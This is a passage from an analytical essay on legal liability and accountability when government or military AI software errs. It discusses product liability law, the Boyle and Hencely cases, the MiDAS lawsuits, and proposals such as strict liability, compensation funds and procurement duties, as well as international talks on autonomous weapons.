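The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. Someone seeking damages from a developer would use the EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if it took care. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

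One of the manufacturer's main defenses is that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A known error tendency weakens this defense, and it cannot succeed if the developer's own test report describes the problem.

Even so, the directive would do little for most victims of faulty government software. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as a seasonal worker's loss of a month's benefits, or a wrongful arrest by itself. It does cover deaths like the taxi driver's, but his family would first have to persuade a European court that it had jurisdiction and that EU law governed a death in a foreign war. The directive also makes only manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, not an agency that merely uses the software.

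A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the seasonal worker more. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 for claims in which the victim has to prove fault. If a claimant showed that a provider or user had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The directive could also have covered claims against public authorities. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The worker must now rely on her own country's rules, and may have to prove that she lost her payments because of the uncorrected flaw rather than the caseworker's independent judgment.

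### Boyle and the duty to warn

American law can protect a military supplier even when its product is defective. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outward against the water pressure. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

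The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, such as safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress has shielded the government from lawsuits over such choices. Suing the supplier would let a jury second-guess the same choice, and suppliers would pass the cost on to the government. The majority sent the case back so the appeals court could clarify whether any reasonable jury could have rejected the defense.

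The first condition could be difficult to meet for software that learns from data. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. State law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still fulfill the contract. A contract for a target recommender that is 90 percent accurate resembles that order. The government has approved a level of performance, but it probably has not considered whether the model should treat visits to many addresses as suspicious. The defense is stronger if officials reviewed that feature and decided to keep it. It is weak for a standard product, since the Court said the government has no significant interest in every detail of a helicopter ordered by model number.

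The second condition is easier to meet, because software that makes the same mistakes in the field as in its acceptance tests may still conform to its specifications. After an update, the supplier would need to show that the new version still conforms.

The third condition directly addresses known errors. The Court explained that without it, a supplier would have a reason to conceal risks, because disclosing them might lose it the contract and it would face no penalty for staying silent. If the developer of the target recommender knows about the taxi drivers and the army does not, the developer must tell the army or lose the defense.

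But the supplier has to disclose only what it knows. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defense covers even blatant defects, as long as the supplier missed them. This objection is especially serious for AI, because a developer can choose which tests to run. If it never tests its software on taxi drivers, it doesn't have to report the problems that test would have revealed. The majority worried that requiring suppliers to identify every defect would discourage them from helping with the design. A duty to run reasonable tests would be a better compromise, since it would not require suppliers to find every defect.

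Goldberg Segalla (2022), a law firm, describes how courts adapt the test to claims that a supplier failed to warn users. The government must have exercised its discretion and approved certain warnings, and the contractor must have provided them and told the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. A developer could therefore be protected if it told procurement officials about a weakness that the approved manual leaves out, even though the officer using the system would never learn of it.

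In an American court, the victim's family might lose against the developer because it warned of the error, and against the government because using the system despite the warning was a protected policy choice. In an international case, however, the warning would be good evidence that the state knew about the error.

### Hencely and contractors in a war zone

Some lower courts had given contractors broader protection in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to extend *Boyle* to Fluor, a contractor that ran services at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor, set off a suicide bomb there. He had made it on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The explosion killed five people and permanently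 disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him.

The Army found that Fluor had supervised Nayeb badly. Base rules required escorts to keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site, but he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. An appeals court still barred Hencely's claim. It held that state law could not apply to a contractor involved in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

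In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine justices rejected that rule. They read Boyle as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the lawsuit challenges. Hencely complained about conduct that the military had not authorized and had apparently forbidden, so holding Fluor liable would not conflict with any military decision. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

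Suppose a contractor runs the target recommender for an American force, which has ordered the contractor to retest the software after every update. The contractor skips a test, and the new version marks a friendly patrol as insurgents. After Hencely, the contractor cannot defeat the injured soldiers' claim merely by showing that they were injured in a war. If the force had ordered the contractor to lower the threshold for marking targets, and that change had caused the mistake, the contractor would have a good defense.

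The approving officer's role complicates this, because the majority accepted, for the sake of argument, that state law might have to give way if a lawsuit challenged something that was reasonably the military's own decision. A contractor would argue that the decision to attack was the military's own. The soldiers would answer that they were suing over the contractor's failure to carry out a test the military had ordered.

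Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, expected Fluor to blame the military for giving Nayeb access to the base although it knew of his past with the Taliban. The trial might then require secret documents and testimony from commanders. This concern would be even more serious in a case about targeting software, because the developer would want to know what the officer saw, how long he looked and why he approved the name. Such evidence would help show who caused the mistake, but a government is unlikely to disclose it willingly.

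### The companies behind MiDAS

Lawsuits over MiDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, raised a similar question about civilian software. Claimants sued FAST Enterprises, which built the system, and CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project. They sued under a federal statute that covers any person who causes a violation of constitutional rights while acting under state authority.

FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person". In its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this as an attempt to blame the computer. The judge quoted the appeals court, which had said in its earlier ruling on the state officials' immunity (summarized in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019) that MiDAS "did not create itself".

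Both companies also argued that Michigan's unemployment agency had made the decisions. The judge refused to end the case on that basis, explaining that a company can be a legal cause of harm even if a state official takes the final step, as long as the official's action was foreseeable.

The evidence against CSG was fairly strong. The state had relied on its expertise to write the project's requirements, including one that the system decide cases "without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended spreading earnings over time when there was no credible evidence of what someone had earned each week, and the agency adopted that method. CSG had given some good advice too, such as making it clear to claimants that the questionnaire was about fraud, but the agency ignored it. CSG still remained in the case because the agency had followed its harmful recommendations.

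FAST had a better argument, since it may have had little control over the agency's policies. But it had configured nearly all of the system and had agreed to produce letters and questionnaires that met legal requirements. It also claimed to have followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge held that this defense did not apply, because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and constitutional law required proper notice. The judge allowed a jury to consider the companies' responsibility but did not find them liable.

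The same ruling treated officials differently according to their positions. The judge dismissed the claim against Debra Singleton, who ran debt collection. She testified that she did not know about the system's alleged 93 percent error rate and had no power to stop collections. Two senior officials remained in the case, the agency's former director and a lawyer who said that his advice against the automatic fraud rules was not followed. They later won on appeal. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided court sharply criticized Michigan's use of the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

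Cahoo ties responsibility to knowledge and control more closely than Boyle does, because the judge looked at what each company and official had contributed. Under this approach, a software company cannot count on the agency's final authority to protect it from liability. The disadvantage for claimants is the difficulty of proving who wrote which requirement. After four years of litigation, witnesses in Cahoo still disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped to write the questionnaires.

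### Federal rules for buying and using AI

American procurers have some duties of their own. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Their stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

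Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. The first memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The second requires agencies to plan for testing and monitoring when they write contracts, which is when they have the most influence over a supplier.

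These rules sensibly address the problem that the procurer and the operator may each assume the other has checked the software, but they leave large gaps. They do not cover AI in national security systems, so they would not govern most targeting software. They would not have covered MiDAS either, because a state agency ran it. They are also instructions to agencies and do not themselves let an injured person sue.

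### When the state rejects the developer's limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises a different problem, because the developer gave its warning openly. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

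The courts have disagreed so far, partly because the government used two laws. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

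Both sides have a reasonable concern. A military cannot easily depend on a supplier that might restrict its software during an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But the developer may know more than anyone else about how its model fails, and it has good reason not to supply the model for a use it considers unsafe. The reported rulings concern security risk and free speech, not whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or whether using it in one would be lawful.

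A state that rejects a contractual limit has still been warned. If the Pentagon put the model into an autonomous weapon and it fired on civilians, the United States could hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. But Amodei's statement did not specify which people or objects the model would confuse. It gave officials a reason to test the model thoroughly for that use, and good results from realistic tests could be an adequate answer. A detailed report that the model mistook ambulances for troop carriers would be much harder to answer without fixing that specific error.

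The designation could also make other suppliers less frank. Boyle protects a supplier from lawsuits if it discloses dangers, which encourages disclosure. But a supplier that expects to lose government business over its objections has a reason to say less, or to run fewer tests. The Pentagon can reply that it objected to Anthropic's restrictions, not its opinion of the model, and a company can warn a customer and still sell without conditions. However, the California court found that the government was punishing speech, which makes that distinction less reassuring.

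## Which proposals would divide responsibility better?

Under present law, the family of someone killed by mistake can lose in an American court against both the developer that disclosed a flaw and the government that used the system anyway. Lawyers and campaigners have proposed several ways to change this. A good proposal would compensate victims and give whoever could have prevented the error a reason to do so. It would also have to work when the evidence is secret, and states would have to accept it.

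Suppose an army uses face matching software to look for wanted insurgents in drone video. In the vendor's tests, 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The procurement office had set a limit of 5 percent, so it accepted the product. Officers in the field later lower the match threshold to get more leads. After a month, a count shows that 12 percent of the matches are now wrong, but the officers keep using the lower threshold. The figures below assume that the original threshold would have given the same error rate in the field as in the tests.

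| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right matches | 960 | 1,320 | 360 |
| Wrong matches | 40 | 180 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Share wrong | 4 percent | 12 percent | 28 percent |

The 12 percent average hides how poor the additional matches are, since more than a quarter of them are wrong.

One of the 180 wrong matches is a plumber who looks like a bomb maker, and he dies in a strike that an officer approved. If his score was above the original threshold, the software would have picked him even if the officers hadn't lowered it. Otherwise, their change led to his death. The army can look up his score in a minute, but his family may never see it. From the totals alone, the chance that the change was responsible is 140 in 180, or about 78 percent.

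### Making the deploying state pay without proof of fault

Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, cites treaties of 1907 and 1977 that require a warring state to pay compensation if it violates the rules of war. These treaties do not require compensation for a family whose relative died in a lawful attack. Under strict liability, the state would owe the family compensation however careful it had been.

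Ronen's *Avoid or compensate?* examines a rule that would require attackers to compensate all civilian victims, even if due care could not have prevented the injury. Ronen calls this "quasi-strict" liability because the state would have to pay without having committed an international wrong. Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes an international regime that would make states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages without convicting anyone of a crime.

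The main advantage is that victims would have much less to prove. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that inscrutable algorithms make it very hard to prove intent or negligence by developers, military leaders or the people who deploy the weapons. Under strict liability, the plumber's family would need to show only that he was a civilian and that the army killed him, regardless of his match score.

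This advantage depends on how widely the rule applies. A rule limited to harm caused by AI would require families to prove that AI was involved, which nobody outside the US government can establish about the Minab school. Under Crootof's broader regime, evidence that an American missile hit the school would be enough, which is a good reason not to write a special liability rule for AI weapons.

Strict liability could make armies consider how often they use a system as well as how carefully. The officers who lowered the threshold gained 360 right matches, and a duty to pay would make the army weigh the 140 additional mistakes against those matches. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the army owes for each death. Suppose that a proper check costs $1,000 per match and always reveals a mistake, and that every unchecked mistake leads to a death. At a 12 percent error rate, 100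 checks cost $100,000 and save 12 people, or about $8,300 per life. At 4 percent, the cost is $25,000 per life. An army that owed $10,000 for each death would save money by checking at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. If it owed only $2,000, paying would be cheaper than checking at either rate.

Ronen anticipates this problem in a section titled "The Bearable Cheapness of Life and Limb", and concludes that both the obligation and how it works would need fine-tuning. Ronen also considers how such a rule would affect the distinction between legal and illegal attacks. If an army pays the same amount after either kind, it may come to treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. A state that broke the law should therefore still owe everything else that state responsibility requires.

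Wars against armed groups are a harder case for strict liability, because insurgents who never pay compensation could hide among civilians partly to increase what the army owes. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) rejects strict liability as the solution to AI errors in war. But the paper is about criminal accountability, where that objection has much more force, since paying a family's losses does not require anyone to go to prison.

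The biggest obstacle is getting states to agree. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. Supporters of war torts hope that states would accept a duty to pay if it carried no accusation of crime. The Iran Air disaster gives this hope some support. Eight days later, the United States offered to compensate the victims' families, though it never admitted liability, while Iran was calling the attack a crime. But a state making voluntary payments can choose the amount and stop whenever it likes, so its willingness to pay is only weak evidence that it would sign a treaty.

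### A fund that pays without a lawsuit

A compensation fund could pay the family without a court case. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) bases its plan on an American program dating from the Second World War, which requires employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for injury or death from the hazards of war. The plan would extend similar payments to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations.

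A rich country could probably afford the cost. Donilon and colleagues estimate that the wars the United States and its allies waged after September 11, 2001 directly killed more than 400,000 civilians. Paying $50,000 for each death would cost $20 billion, a small share of the trillions the United States spent on those wars. Other forces killed many of these civilians, so an American fund would owe less.

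A fund would do less to prevent errors. If the money comes from the general budget, the officers who lowered the threshold lose nothing when the plumber's family is paid. The government could charge payments to the unit or software program responsible, but the managers of that unit or program would then have a reason to insist that the plumber was an insurgent.

The army should not decide who counts as a civilian. For years, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia, so a compensation fund that relied on its figures would have paid almost nobody. An independent office could accept other evidence, such as death certificates, employers' statements and neighbors' testimony, and require the army to rebut it. Some insurgents' families would probably receive money by mistake. That seems tolerable if the alternative is to turn away most civilians, though it could make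 the fund politically unpopular.

### When two states contribute to one death

The legal scholar André Nollkaemper and five colleagues published another proposal in 2020, the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law. The principles cover cases in which several states or international organizations commit wrongful acts that contribute to a single injury. Each can then owe reparation for the whole injury, so the victim does not have to work out which part each caused.

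In the plumber's case, the principles would not divide responsibility between the procurement office and the officers, because both belong to the same state, and would not apply to the private vendor. They would matter if an ally had bought the software and kept running it for the army after learning about the 12 percent error rate. If both states had broken their obligations, a claimant could seek full compensation from either state, and that state could then ask the other to contribute.

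A similar case arose over phosphate mining on Nauru, which Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered together. In 1992, the International Court of Justice let Nauru proceed against Australia alone. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and the other two governments contributed A$12 million each.

However, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state. If the army's breach depended on whether its ally had broken the law, the ally could block the case by staying away. The claimant must also prove a wrong by each state from which it seeks money, which is harder when two governments are keeping secrets instead of one. Scholars wrote the principles, which draw heavily on existing law but do not bind states.

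### Duties for the office that buys the system

The procurement office may have had the best opportunity to prevent the plumber's death, although it cannot easily compensate his family. The office accepted software that met its 5 percent limit in a test, but the limit meant little afterwards because the contract did not stop officers from changing the threshold.

A better contract would apply the limit to the software as officers use it. It would require a new test before anyone lowers the threshold, give the army's inspectors access to test data and logs, and name an official outside the unit who can suspend the software. The army also has to tell industry its legal requirements early, or it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and fielding software that might break the law.

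Such duties build on commitments that many states have already made. The United States developed the non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, reports that 54 states had endorsed it. These states agreed that relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care", that their own defense staff should be able to audit the methods and data behind military AI, and that users should have enough training to understand a system's limits. West suggests that appropriate care means making conscious decisions informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target, the environment and the law. An officer who lowers a threshold without asking how that affects errors would not meet this standard.

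A power to suspend also needs a rule for when to use it. Suppose inspectors check 100 random matches each month and suspend the software if nine or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 12 percent, they have about an 86 percent chance of suspending it in the first month. If the rate is still 4 percent, they have about a 2 percent chance of suspending it needlessly in any given month. Checking 100 identities in a war zone takes work, but far less than checking all 1,500.

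The army would still be policing itself. An official who suspends the software during an offensive may anger commanders, and that could be the wrong decision if soldiers are relying on the software to find rocket crews. An army with no other software will be especially reluctant to suspend it. A partial suspension would often be better. In this case, the official could restore the original threshold, which would remove 140 wrong matches but keep 960 right ones.

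Human Rights Watch calls for a much broader suspension, with an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have safeguards such as reliable data, meaningful human control and traceability. It argues that withdrawing a system after fielding it too early is not enough, because armies should not test on real people. This argument is strong against fielding untested software, but weaker against software that has passed realistic tests or that an army uses only to cross-check targets its officers have already chosen.

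### Making the developer keep warning

The vendor disclosed its 4 percent error rate, but that figure applies to only one threshold. A useful disclosure would show how the error rate rises as the threshold falls, and which people the software confuses. If the vendor's tests showed a 12 percent error rate at the lower threshold and the vendor withheld that result, it should answer for the omission. If it gave the army the full results, the officers who ignored them bear more of the responsibility.

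A seller's duty to warn its customers should continue after delivery. American product liability law offers a model, since a seller may have to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers after a sale if it can identify and reach them. A company that sells targeting software to four armies can do both. If it learns from one army that the software confuses plumbers' tools with bomb parts, it should warn the other three before they make the same mistake.

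Continuing warnings would also make it harder for users to remain unaware of risks. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users of autonomous weapons can stay unaware of a risk even after an earlier incident has killed civilians. An officer who sees one strange mistake may take it for bad luck, but a vendor with reports of 30 similar mistakes can recognize a pattern. Once the vendor has told the army, the officer can no longer claim to have been unaware of the risk.

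But the vendor can warn only about what it knows, and armies may refuse to share their results. They have a legitimate reason, because an enemy who learned what confuses the software could exploit it. The vendor could send its warnings confidentially, but these would not help a family that never sees them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, points out that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product. A person whom the military wrongly targeted is in a much weaker position.

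An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after strikes, treaty-level liability for civilian harm caused by AI, and independent investigations with binding access, modeled on the rules for air accidents. Independent investigators could find the plumber's match score without publishing the software's weaknesses. But the aviation model has a serious flaw here, because the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. Iran, for example, investigated the downing of Flight PS752 by its own missiles. An investigation of a military strike would need leaders from outside the state that carried out the strike.

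### Telling the legislature first

The law could also require a government to tell legislators about a risky system before using it. In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks suggested regulating the most dangerous national security AI somewhat like covert action. American law requires the president to approve a covert action in writing and, in most cases, to inform congressional committees before it begins. A similar rule for the army's software would require a senior official to sign a document stating what the software does and how often it errs.

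This proposal is modest, but it would address secrecy directly, since committee members can read documents that a court might never see. It could also stop ministers from later saying that nobody had told them about the danger. A defense law from December 2024 already requires the Pentagon to send Congress annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but software that only recommends names to an officer would probably fall outside that requirement.

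Notice before purchase would give legislators the 4 and 5 percent figures, but not the 12 percent figure. The law would have to require a second notice when officers change a system in a way that significantly affects its errors. Even then, legislators may lack the technical staff to question the figures and may not be free to discuss them in public. A government could also claim that their silence meant the legislature had approved the risk.

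### Who would answer for the plumber's death?

The proposals have different strengths, and none does well on everything.

| Proposal | Would the family get paid? | Who has more reason to prevent the error? | Does it work with secret evidence? | Would states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if a court can hear the claim | The state, if payments are high enough | Mostly | Unlikely soon |
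| No-fault fund | Yes, if an independent office decides | Few people, unless units or programs bear the cost | Mostly | Possibly, as a national program |
| Shared responsibility | Only after proof of a wrong | Allies | Poorly | In part, since it draws on existing law |
| Procurer duties | No | The buyer and the officers | Yes, for inspectors with access | Fairly likely |
| Developer warnings | No | The developer | Yes for the army, poorly for the family | Fairly likely |
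| Notice to legislatures | No | Ministers | Yes, inside a committee | Depends on the country |

A sensible arrangement would combine a fund with duties for the buyer and the developer. The fund would pay the family before anyone had established whose mistake it was. Officials with access to the logs could determine that afterwards, and the state could recover money from a vendor that had concealed a known flaw. A country could adopt all of this through its own laws and contracts.

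| Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The plumber's death | His family, through the fund |
| The officers | Lowering the threshold, and carrying on after they saw 12 percent | Their commanders, or a criminal court if their conduct was criminal |
| The procurement office | Letting officers change the threshold without a new test | Ministers and the legislature |
| The vendor | The accuracy of its 4 percent figure, and its warnings about lower thresholds | The state, under the contract |

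If the log shows that the plumber scored above the original threshold, the officers' change did not cause his death. The officers would still have to answer for continuing at 12 percent, but an investigation of the death should focus on why the army attacked someone based on a match it knew could be wrong. The family would receive the same payment either way.

### Where the international talks stand

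States are mainly negotiating about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that their review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because major military powers including the United States and Russia opposed one. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

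This was a compromise between positions that The Straits Times reported before the conference in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed leaving the legal form open. The result keeps the chair's two-year timetable but leaves the legal form open, as the three European states proposed. The Swiss government called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument.

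Opponents of a treaty, including Israel, say that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. West partly supports the legal argument, concluding that existing rules on command and state responsibility are enough to keep people accountable for military AI. On this view, the priority is to make systems predictable and to train and discipline the people who use them.

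Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

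Edwards cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favor of a treaty, but halfway through the conference the group published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Either figure is a large share of the world's governments, but under the consensus rule a single party can block a treaty.

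Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, as opponents of a new treaty argue, but this does not show that it is sufficient. It leaves victims of lawful attacks without compensation and sets no detailed standards for testing. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help the plumber's family either. An officer approved the strike, so the software would probably fall outside the treaty, and the reported dispute in Geneva was over prohibitions and legal form, not payments to victims.

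The UN's newer talks on military AI cover systems like this one. In June 2026, governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for informal exchanges that the General Assembly had set up for discussion, not treaty negotiation. Human Rights Watch urged states to use them to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviews after attacks, and to create accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

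The third forum is a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023 and which produces voluntary commitments. Human Rights Watch complains that the commitments' abstract language about "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have under international law. Despite the broad wording, China declined to endorse the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration, and China and the United States, which have the largest militaries, were not among them.
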